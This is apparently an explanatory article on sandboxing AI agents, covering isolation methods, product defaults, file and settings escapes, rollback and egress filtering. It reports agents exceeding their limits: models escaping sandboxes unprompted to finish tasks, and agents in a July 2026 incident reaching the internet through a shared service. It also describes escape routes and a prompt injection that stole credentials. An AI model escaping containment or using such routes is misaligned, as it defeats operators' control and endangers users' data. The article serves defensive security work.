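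A container packages the same kernel features with a private set of files. The script sees only those files and any host files the operator has made available. The container also has its own network namespace, where a firewall can block connections to unapproved destinations. However, its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw in a permitted call could expose the whole host. For this reason manveerc, in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, argues that standard containers shared by several customers can't safely hold agents that run arbitrary code. That seems too sweeping, since the risk also depends on which calls a filter lets through and what else is on the machine.

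A user namespace can limit the damage if an attacker escapes the container. It maps the container's administrator to an ordinary account on the host, so the attacker has few rights there. OpenShell supports user namespaces on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, but leaves them off by default.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the script's system calls and handles them in its own code, making only a limited set of calls to the host. The script can open only the files the operator has given gVisor, and the script's network connections pass through gVisor's own network code. To escape, an attacker must usually find one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host that gVisor still uses. Each system call takes longer, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down more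 than one doing a long calculation.

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete guest operating system on simulated hardware. The guest's kernel looks for the password file on a virtual disk, which doesn't contain the file unless someone has shared it. Traffic leaves through a virtual network card, and the host controls where it can go. A script that takes over the guest's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the layer that runs the guest, to reach the host. MicroVMs, such as those made with Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of the devices of an ordinary computer, so there is less code to attack and less to start.

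WebAssembly is a portable program format, first developed for web browsers, that has no instruction for making a system call. A WebAssembly module can use only its own memory and the functions provided by the program that loads it, so it can't open files or network connections unless that program provides functions for doing so. This works well for a small tool that parses invoices, but poorly for a coding agent, because most of the compilers and command-line tools such an agent needs exist only as ordinary programs.

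| Kind of isolation | Still shared with the host | Code that must be correct | What has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | Kernel and any permitted files | Host kernel, rule setup, network proxy | One process |
| Container | Kernel | Host kernel, container software, firewall | A process with its own files |
| User-space kernel | A limited part of the kernel | The added kernel and the host code it uses | The added kernel |
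| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | Hypervisor, virtual devices, processor's VM support | A guest operating system |
| WebAssembly | Often the loading program's process | Translator or interpreter, functions handed over | One module |

Every option in the table also depends on the operator choosing the right settings. For example, a VM offers little protection to a password file in a folder that the operator has shared with the VM.

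Start-up times broadly follow the same order, apart from WebAssembly. Anthropic uses three of these methods in its own products. According to its comparison, Claude Code's sandbox has low latency, code run on claude.ai has to wait for a container to start, and Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, has to wait for a full VM to boot. A VM also needs memory for its own operating system.

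Strong isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies evaluating Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its VM. The reason was the same isolation that confined the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Confining the tools or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). If the bookkeeper denies sandboxed commands access to her password file, the invoice script can't open it, but the agent's file-reading tool still can unless a separate permission rule prevents it.

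Confining the whole agent closes this gap. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a package that applies the same Seatbelt or Bubblewrap rules to the entire Claude Code process, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. The package is still a research preview. Anthropic recommends using this package, a container or a VM for work without approval prompts, and says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

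The wider boundary has to allow more access, though, because Claude Code must contact the model service and write to its own settings folder. Everything else inside the boundary gets the same access unless the user adds narrower rules. Some files written to that folder can take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch (see the next section). The command sandbox stops commands from changing most of the folder. Using both layers avoids some of this excess access, because the inner one can restrict commands more tightly than the agent itself.

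NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends starting the whole agent inside the secure runtime. Plugins and tools then run within the same boundary, and any subagent gets its own runtime with limits it can't exceed. NVIDIA argues that a sandbox offered as just another tool gives no security, because the agent can choose not to use it.

This is right about optional tools, but it applies only partly to Claude Code, whose runtime starts the sandbox without the model having to choose it. The weak point is that after a command fails, the model can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user, a classifier or an existing permission rule approves the request, depending on the settings. Users and administrators can turn these retries off.

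Confining the whole agent can make a product less reliable. In Cowork's first design, the agent loop ran inside the VM, so no outside process had the authority to make exceptions for it. But if the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact, because the VM still restricts the code the agent runs. That claim is reasonable for the invoice script but less so for the loop, which reads untrusted text and now runs on the host, where a flaw in its parser could do more damage. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the host. It treats these servers like any other software a user installs, so the VM no longer limits what a malicious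 one can do.

### Placing the permission check

Wherever the boundary is, some component has to allow or block each request to cross it. If this component runs in the agent's own process, a flaw in the code that handles untrusted text could disable it. This would resemble the weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in all four runtimes they examined.

In OpenShell, a program called the supervisor runs inside each sandbox but outside the agent's process. It starts the agent with reduced rights and enforces the policy, while a gateway outside the sandbox stores the policy and distributes updates, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. An operator can change network rules while the agent runs, but must create a new sandbox to change file or process rules.

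Placing every check outside the sandbox would protect the checks better but give them less information to work with. OpenShell's proxy uses the kernel's records to identify which program opened each connection, so it can let the mail program reach the mail server and block the invoice script, though both run in the same sandbox. A firewall outside a VM can't distinguish between the two programs because it receives only the VM's combined traffic.

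Anthropic faced the same tradeoff in Cowork. After a flaw in its network controls, it put a new proxy inside the VM because requests from the user's session could be identified only there. At Anthropic's servers, they were indistinguishable from other customers' requests. An attacker who took full control of the guest could interfere with controls like this proxy. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's VM. The guest enforces four of them, and only the other two would still work after such a takeover.

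*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows divided arrangements like these. A reference monitor may consist of several checkpoints, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. The paper also assumes that the model may attack the checkpoints, so any checkpoint it can reach must withstand hostile requests. Cowork's division fits that advice fairly well, because the checks that need detailed knowledge of the session run inside and the limits that must survive a takeover are outside.

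### What three products do by default

Claude Code, Codex and OpenShell use many of the same kernel features, but their default settings differ considerably. The table's first column applies once the user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What runs inside? | Shell commands | Commands that the model generates | The whole agent |
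| Where can it write? | Project folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders | Working and temporary folders |
| What network access does it start with? | None until someone approves a host | None | None except to listed destinations and the configured model service |

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Users have to list the files they want to protect. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Commands also run unconfined on native Windows, which the sandbox doesn't support.

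Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Users had been approving about 93% of prompts, and they paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Fewer prompts could help them notice the ones that matter, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

Codex needs approval to edit files outside the workspace or to run commands that use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A second model can review these requests in place of the user, but it doesn't check actions that the sandbox already permits. OpenAI's *Permissions* says the user can also choose a stricter read-only profile or one that removes the sandbox restrictions. Codex has a separate sandbox for Windows.

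The cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and stored secrets to install what the project needs. The service then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. In the bookkeeper's case, the invoice script would never run in the same environment as the password for downloading private software.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw packages OpenClaw and other agents to run inside OpenShell. NVIDIA's overview of NemoClaw describes the sandbox as granting no access by default, but the OpenShell guide lists several system folders that the agent can read from the start. Landlock, which enforces the file restrictions, is also set to "best effort" by default, so if the kernel doesn't support it, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and logs a serious warning. Operators can instead require Landlock, which prevents the sandbox from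 starting without it.

OpenShell's rules for individual web requests also start in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. The proxy still blocks unlisted destinations. But if an operator permits a service and writes a rule against deleting its records, an agent can delete them anyway until the operator turns on enforcement. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to avoid breaking legitimate work. This is sensible during a trial, but dangerous if the operator forgets to turn on enforcement afterward.

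In both Claude Code and OpenShell, a missing operating-system feature can leave the agent running with less protection than the user expects. The stricter settings prevent this but sacrifice some reliability. A similar tradeoff led Anthropic to redesign Cowork.

### A scale for enforcement strength

Because the word "sandbox" covers such different arrangements, some developers have tried to score them. The blogger georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, rates how hard a control is to bypass:

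- 0: There is no control.
- 1: The control is cooperative, so a process can ignore it.
- 2: Software enforces the control.
- 3: The kernel enforces the control, and the process can't undo it.
- 4: The control is structural, meaning that the thing to attack doesn't exist.

The taxonomy applies this scale separately to seven layers: computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, actions and monitoring. Separate scores help because one strong layer can hide a weak one. E2B, a hosted service that runs code in Firecracker microVMs, gets 4 for computing but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets in its environment. If the invoice script had a mail password and an open network connection, it could send the password away without attacking the VM. georgebuilds considers a strong VM with an open network and exposed credentials the most common setup, and says it gives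 a false sense of security.

A rating of 4 seems too generous for a microVM's computing layer, because a microVM still has a hypervisor and virtual devices that an attacker could target. The description of that rating is a much better fit for a secret that never enters the sandbox. The taxonomy is at version 1.0 and the community has yet to review it, so its scores are best read as one developer's judgments.

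A single score also can't show how much of the agent a control covers. Claude Code gets 3 for files, which is fair for sandboxed shell commands. Its file tools, however, follow permission rules in Claude Code's own software, which would rate about 2. Since an attacker can choose the easier route, the overall strength is

min(3, 2) = 2

The same problem affects the taxonomy's method for combining products, which takes the higher score in each layer. The combined score is correct only if the higher-scoring product covers every route. For example, a sandbox rated 3 that confines only shell commands does not restrict a file tool that runs outside it.

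### The objection from capable models

None of these scores measure the attacker's skill. One objection is that if models become good enough at finding flaws, they will eventually escape any sandbox. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

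The result is only indirect evidence about sandboxes, because the models started with access to a network of services, whereas the invoice script might have no network access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was responding and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A Windows protection based on virtualization was also disabled. Still, AISI had hardened the network and planted no route through it. The models found one by doing their own security research, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

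Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox, without anyone asking them to, in order to complete a task. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also got past their restrictions. It would therefore be a mistake to design a sandbox assuming that the model won't look for a way out.

The usual reply is to keep the trusted computing base small, because each piece of trusted code that the agent can reach is a possible way out. A sandbox with fewer and simpler interfaces gives even a skilled attacker less to exploit. Anthropic adds that the established components it uses (hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor) have been dependable, while a network proxy it built itself allowed files to leak. This is a good reason to use established components, but they have mostly been tested by human attackers. Models that can research new attacks with little effort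 may find flaws that people missed.

Nested barriers make an attacker find more than one flaw. If P(A) is the chance of getting through the inner barrier, the chance of getting through both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose two barriers each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if one kernel flaw would break both, as it might with a Bubblewrap sandbox inside a container, the chance could be as high as 10%. Running the container inside a VM makes such a shared failure less likely because it adds a separate kernel and a hypervisor.

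Nesting can also weaken the inner barrier. Bubblewrap often can't start normally inside a container, so Claude Code offers a weaker mode that exposes more information about other processes. OpenAI suggests relying on the container alone when Codex's own sandbox won't work there. Operators who want two barriers need to test that both are active. The security company CrowdStrike says in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that it uses seven layers and that none of its offensive agents has escaped so far. This is encouraging, but it is a vendor's account of its own system and can't show how the layers would fare against a more capable model.

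Limiting what the sandbox can reach is the defense that depends least on the attacker's skill. If the invoice script's sandbox contains one PDF and no credentials, the script can't steal a password without escaping first. Running the sandbox on a separate machine, away from the bookkeeper's own files, would limit the damage even after an escape. This protection is limited because a useful agent needs access to something. For example, an agent that can send email can misuse that permission without leaving the sandbox.

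Faster patching shortens the time in which a known flaw can be exploited. After the AISI result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and remove unnecessary internet access, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The test systems had no updates from September 2026 or later. But patching can't fix a flaw that defenders don't know about, and an agent that finds one can use it immediately.

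These measures make an escape harder and reduce what an attacker gains from it. They don't guarantee that any of these sandboxes will hold against current models, let alone future ones. The AISI test measured attacks on a company network, so it doesn't estimate how often the same models would escape from a well-configured microVM with no network access. AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network.

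## Files and settings that pass between the sandbox and the host

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice script can write to only one folder, and its sandbox enforces that limit perfectly. The script saves a spreadsheet there that contains a macro, a small program stored inside the document. When she opens the spreadsheet in her office program, the macro runs with that program's permissions, so it can read the saved passwords that the sandbox kept from the script.

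The script never left its sandbox, which restricts the processes inside but not what other programs later do with the files those processes leave behind. The office program is a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of whoever wrote the macro. Software projects carry more of this risk than office documents. Developers have long used project files to specify how to build, test and launch a program, and some tools act on those files as soon as someone opens the folder.

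An agent's real reach is therefore larger than its sandbox:

reach = S ∪ A(p₁) ∪ A(p₂) ∪ … ∪ A(pₙ)

An agent can do whatever its sandbox permits, plus whatever it can make programs outside the sandbox do by writing files that they act on. If one of those programs runs arbitrary code from a project file with the user's full permissions, the agent can do anything the user can.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, reported in July that four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity) could escape their sandboxes. They almost always did so by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. Cursor's developers patched their editor, and OpenAI patched Codex and paid a bounty. Pillar also lists as fixed a flaw that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI shared. Google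 accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. It didn't patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Google's reason was that an attack needs a user who trusts a malicious project. That makes an attack harder, but developers open other people's projects every day. Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The patches from other vendors are therefore better evidence of the problem's severity than Pillar's own ratings.

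### Container settings that anyone might have written

The same mistaken trust can also apply to the settings used to build the sandbox, which may come from an untrusted source. Before OpenClaw starts a Docker container for the agent's tools, it reads settings that specify which host folders the container can see, which network it joins and which kernel security profiles apply. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code passed these settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that an operator had written them. But a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent session with access to the stored settings could also supply them.

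OpenClaw relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation and did not stop settings from overriding them. Whoever controlled the settings could share sensitive parts of the host with the container, connect it to the host's network or switch off the security profiles. The container would then protect very little. The original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10.

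The 691-line fix removed only 6 lines of old code. Its core is a new 208-line module that simplifies the path of each shared folder, so that an indirectly written path can't bypass the check, and then compares it with a list of forbidden host paths, mostly system folders. The module also rejects any folder that contains a forbidden one.

This list limits the effect of the mistaken assumption but doesn't correct it. The module checks the content of a setting, not who wrote it, so an attacker's setting passes if it names a folder that isn't on the list. The list printed in the study covers the operating system's own folders but not, for example, a user's tax records.

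Later advisories support this reading. OpenClaw 2026.2.23 refused one setting that weakened the container's network isolation but accepted a related one, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026). GCVE's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) describes a gap in the path checks. By then the module also had a list of allowed folders, which is a safer default, but a path could pass both lists and later lead somewhere else. The developers fixed this in the next version by resolving each path to its real location before comparing it with the lists.

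A more complete fix would store container settings where only the operator can write, and would reject settings from anywhere else. If agents need some flexibility, the operator could prepare a few container configurations and let the agent choose one by name. The path checks would still be worth keeping because operators make mistakes too, but security would no longer depend on listing every dangerous path.

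### Checks that go out of date

The path that later led somewhere else is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something at one moment and relies on the result at another. If the check happens at time t₁ and the use at t₂, the check protects the use only when

state(t₁) = state(t₂)

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent compares the invoice with her purchase order, and both show $1,240. The invoice is on a website that the supplier controls. If the supplier changes the amount before the agent reads it again to fill in the spreadsheet, the agent will enter an amount that it never checked against the purchase order. Agents leave more time for such changes than ordinary programs do, because the model may spend seconds or minutes producing output between two tool calls.

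*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 user tasks for studying these flaws in agents. It tests three defenses: rewriting prompts, monitoring whether the checked state has changed, and fusing tools so that a check and the action that depends on it happen in one call. Together, the three defenses reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

Operating systems offer a more dependable remedy for files. A program can open a file once, then check and use that open file instead of looking up its name again. Redirecting the name in the meantime doesn't change which file the program has open. Sandbox code must also guard against such redirection. Corgea's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* describes a race condition in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.22 that could redirect the sandbox's file writes outside the intended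 folder.

The two patched Claude Code flaws described earlier also involved timing, because they took effect before the user had decided to trust a project. The first let the project's code run, but it affected only users who started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). GitHub rated its severity 8.7 out of 10.

The second, which scored 5.3, exposed API keys. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent requests meant for the model service, and Claude Code read those settings and sent requests before it showed the trust prompt, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*.

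Rashidi usefully compares the first flaw to a time-of-check to time-of-use race, but the order of events is different. In a typical race, something changes after the check, whereas here Claude Code acted before the user answered, so the answer came too late to matter. Fixing this requires treating the whole project, including any setting that changes how the runtime behaves, as plain data until the user has decided.

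An ordinary race can still follow. A user may trust a project on Monday and download an update on Friday that changes its settings. A runtime can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the settings when the user approves them, calculated with a hash function H, and loading them later only if

H(settings now) = H(settings approved)

If the fingerprints differ, the runtime asks again. It also has to load the same copy it fingerprinted, because the file could change between those two steps.

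### Separating the agent's output from the host's settings

The most direct way to protect settings is to put them where the agent can't write. An operator can leave the settings folder out of the sandbox or make it read-only. The operator also has to prevent the agent from creating new settings files, because many programs load optional ones if they exist.

It is difficult to separate the files a coding agent may write from the files the host acts on, because a project's build file is both. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write anywhere in the project. Users have reported agents with this access overwriting credentials and changing the editor's security settings. Claude Code has a similar problem with its settings folder, which it has to write to.

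When the output is simple, a separate folder solves most of this problem. The invoice script could write its result to a folder that no host program searches for settings. A small program outside the sandbox would then read the file, check that it contains a single number and copy that number into the bookkeeper's spreadsheet. This would keep a macro from getting through, although the amount could still be wrong.

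Software can't be reduced to a number, so the programs that handle it have to treat the agent's output as untrusted. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. They would also require approval when an agent creates or changes anything the host runs automatically, and keep a record of which files the agent wrote. The record is useful only if the agent can't edit it and it survives when someone copies or renames a file.

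Putting more programs under the agent's restrictions can interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Frequent offers to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox also encourage users to turn the sandbox off.

### Staging changes until someone reviews them

Staging avoids part of this conflict. The agent works on what looks like the real file system, but its changes go to a separate area and reach the real files only after the user accepts them.

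Zhong and colleagues designed such a system, YoloFS, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 runtimes. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

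Prompt injection was a factor in only 21 of the 290 reports, while wrong actions by the model, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive, were a factor in 130. A defense against hostile text alone would therefore miss many of the failures that users complain about. These counts don't measure how often agents cause harm, because people report only some incidents and popular products attract more reports.

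YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary file system. It handles a session in four steps:

1. When a command writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the change there. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
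3. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes or alter its access rules.

Programs outside the sandbox read the original files until the user accepts the agent's changes, so a settings file the agent writes can affect them only after that. The user's review is therefore the trust boundary, and it protects the host only if the user notices a dangerous settings file, possibly among hundreds of harmless changes.

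The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. Two of those three involved overwritten configuration files, and changes to such files often matter most for the host.

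The projects in these tests were only 10 to 41 lines long, which made unexpected changes easier to spot. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a user would have caught the remaining three. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of requests to the user was 0.4 per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. Staging appears to disrupt ordinary use very little, at least for tasks that consist of a single file operation.

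Git, the usual system for recording versions of code, can't fully do the same job. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can usually overwrite, and it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. Ignored files often include those with secrets.

### Snapshots and what rollback leaves behind

Restoring files doesn't restore the programs that were using them. A running program may still have in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists, or keep using settings it loaded before the rollback. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves files and the memory of running processes together, between the agent's actions.

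DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, so a rollback switches back to the old layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from it. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds, which fits into the time the agent spends waiting for the model. Rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory. In the same tests, a self-hosted version of the commercial sandbox E2B took about 425 milliseconds to restore.

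DeltaBox is designed for agents that explore many possible solutions and for training models, not for recovering from attacks. It doesn't save the guest operating system's kernel or files outside the task's folder. Damage to either would survive a rollback, so a user who suspects an attack should discard the whole virtual machine and start a clean one.

Other products save different parts of an agent's state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared 12 systems and sorted them into three groups:

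| What the system saves | Example | What a rollback leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and progress through the task | LangGraph | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Project files, sometimes with the conversation | Cline | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| Files and memory of the whole sandbox | E2B | Outside services |

A partial rollback can create a new security flaw. Suppose an agent removes malware from a project, then scans the project and records that it is clean. If someone restores the old files but keeps the agent's record, the scan result is out of date, and the agent may release the infected version as verified. A fingerprint would help here too, because the runtime could tie the scan result to the exact files scanned. Wu and colleagues ran 1,735 tests on five systems and found that failures of this general kind were common.

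Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox can't undo effects outside it. If the bookkeeper's agent has emailed the supplier, the supplier still has the message after a rollback. A rollback can't make a leaked password secret again either, so YoloFS asks before a command reads a sensitive file.

Rollback can repeat an action that affects systems outside the sandbox. Suppose the agent pays the $1,240 invoice, the session crashes and the runtime restores a snapshot from before the payment. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks can detect duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the model may generate a new number the second time, and the supplier then receives $2,480. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code, an open model and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without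 a restore did.

One-time approvals have the same weakness. A restored agent may hold an approval it has already used, and the service will accept it again unless it keeps its own record of used approvals. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, the service accepted both attempts to reuse an approval when it kept no such record and rejected every attempt when it did.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the restored state. If the agent repeats an action after a rollback, the runtime would return the recorded result instead of performing the action again. If the new request differs in a way that matters, such as a different recipient, the runtime would block it until someone explicitly approves a new course. The researchers haven't built this system yet. Their design uses a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing, and an attacker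 might be able to fool that model.

If the outside service cooperates, there are simpler options. Dong and colleagues suggest transactions that the service can cancel, actions that compensate for earlier ones, and outputs that the runtime holds back until the work is final. Holding back outputs extends staging from files to messages. The bookkeeper's agent would save its email to the supplier as a draft, and the runtime would send it only after she had accepted the spreadsheet.

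## Network access and credentials

The bookkeeper can't recall a password once it has reached a stranger's server, so a runtime must control outgoing network traffic (egress) before it leaves the sandbox. The invoice agent needs to reach only the mail server, the spreadsheet service and the model service. If the operator blocks everything else, a hijacked agent has far fewer places to send the bookkeeper's files.

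### How the filter works

An egress filter refuses connections by default and allows a list of named destinations. It works only if programs in the sandbox have no other way out, which is why Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach only its proxy. According to Anthropic, a request then goes through these steps:

1. A command asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as the spreadsheet service, by name.
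2. The proxy looks for the name on its lists of denied and allowed hosts. The allowed list starts empty. Depending on the settings, a name on neither list goes to the user or a classifier for a decision, or the proxy refuses it.
3. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind it.
4. The proxy refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. Otherwise it connects and relays the traffic.

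The last check exists because the owner of a domain name decides which address it points to, so an approved name could point to the operator's own internal systems. Cloud machines, for example, often have an internal address where programs can collect credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an approved name pointed to.

The proxy also has to check a domain name before looking it up, because the lookup can send the name, and any data it contains, to a server run by the domain's owner. The Claude Code attack described earlier got keys out this way, through a diagnostic command that needed no approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10 and says version 1.0.4 fixed it.

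With the sandbox on, preventing this leak no longer depends on which commands are listed as safe, because a sandboxed command can't send lookups itself and the proxy looks up only names that have passed the check. But users have to turn the sandbox on, and without it they still depend on the list.

Approvals can last longer than the task that needed them. If the user answers "yes" to a request for a new host, Claude Code allows that host for the rest of the session, and another option saves the approval for future sessions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the model lists the hosts each command needs, and a classifier reviews the list and the command. Each approval ends when the command does. This is closer to least privilege, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy.

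Claude Code's own web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox, so an operator who wants all traffic to go through one filter has to confine the whole agent. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container that has no network and can reach only a proxy on the host, and a VM that has no external network card and reaches a similar proxy through a private channel.

### What an approved name permits

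A list of allowed host names limits which servers an agent can reach, but not what it can do there. The invoice agent's list has to include the mail server so that the agent can read the supplier's email. But the mail server also sends email, so this entry can let a hijacked agent send messages to any address.

Sites that many people share have a similar problem. Docker, which makes container software, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including content that users upload. An attacker can have an account there too. In general, data can pass from one party, a, to another, b, if

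W(a) ∩ R(b) ≠ ∅

W(a) is the set of places a can write to, and R(b) is the set of places b can read from. An allowlist restricts where the agent can write but not who else can read those places. The same condition applies if a and b are sandboxes. If both can read and write to the same service, they can exchange data through it even if neither can contact the other directly.

An approved service may also make its own requests. NVIDIA lists this among the common gaps in agent systems because an allowed interface can move data, create computing resources or cause other effects that the operator's controls don't cover.

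The most serious example so far is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents got around their isolation through a shared service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that three principles failed:

- **Complete mediation:** OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the service could make unauthorized requests on the agents' behalf.
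- **Secure information flow:** Agents in separate sandboxes could communicate through the service's shared storage.
- **Least privilege:** Access intended for fetching software packages gave the agents access to the internet.

The paper reasonably argues that the incident doesn't show containment is hopeless, because the principles had not been applied to the whole boundary, including shared services. But it also concedes that such boundaries are hard to build and test when they depend on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI had already rebuilt the service once, in early July, and agents regained internet access through it almost immediately.

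OpenAI's new controls aim to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to gain access to the internet or another internal network. An operator with fewer resources could get some of the same benefit from a package store that holds copies downloaded in advance, accepts no uploads from sandboxes and has no internet connection. Agents can't use such a store to forward requests to the internet or leave messages.

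A flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running code, also involved an approved server contacting an unapproved one. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at the security startup AIR had found that code in the sandbox could trigger this contact and so pass information out. The sandbox itself never contacted the unapproved server, so its filter had nothing to block.

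AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a patch. The startup had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Operators can reduce this kind of risk without waiting for a patch by approving fewer servers and keeping secrets out of the sandbox.

### The proxy as trusted code

A proxy that decides which traffic may leave is part of the trusted computing base, because an error in it can remove the protection entirely. Claude Code's proxy has had at least two such errors. SecurityWeek reports that in one version, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it instead. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan later found that a malformed host name could get past the filter, and says Anthropic patched the flaw silently.

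The web-fetching tool's separate check for trusted domains was also faulty. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes insufficient validation of web addresses, which let Claude Code send automatic requests to domains an attacker controlled.

These flaws are implementation bugs, but two of them resemble the failure of OpenClaw's command filter. In both, a check on text let through something it should have refused. A sturdier design would parse each name once, reject anything malformed, and use the parsed result for both the check and the connection. An operator can also test the filter at start-up by attempting a connection it should refuse, which would have exposed the inverted setting.

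By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that a program supplies, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that malicious code may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one, even if the proxy checks the name correctly.

A proxy can inspect the real request if it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again before sending it on. Programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate. This also makes a compromise of the proxy more damaging, because the proxy handles every document and password sent through it in readable form.

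### Where to keep the key

The damage from a hijacked agent also depends on where the operator keeps its credentials. The operator can give the agent access to the mailbox and the spreadsheet in three common ways. If the supplier's email contains an injection and the model follows it, each leaves the attacker with something different.

The simplest way to give an agent a key is to put it in the agent's environment, where any program the agent runs can read it. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude generated. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker then only needed a prompt injection that convinced Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions.

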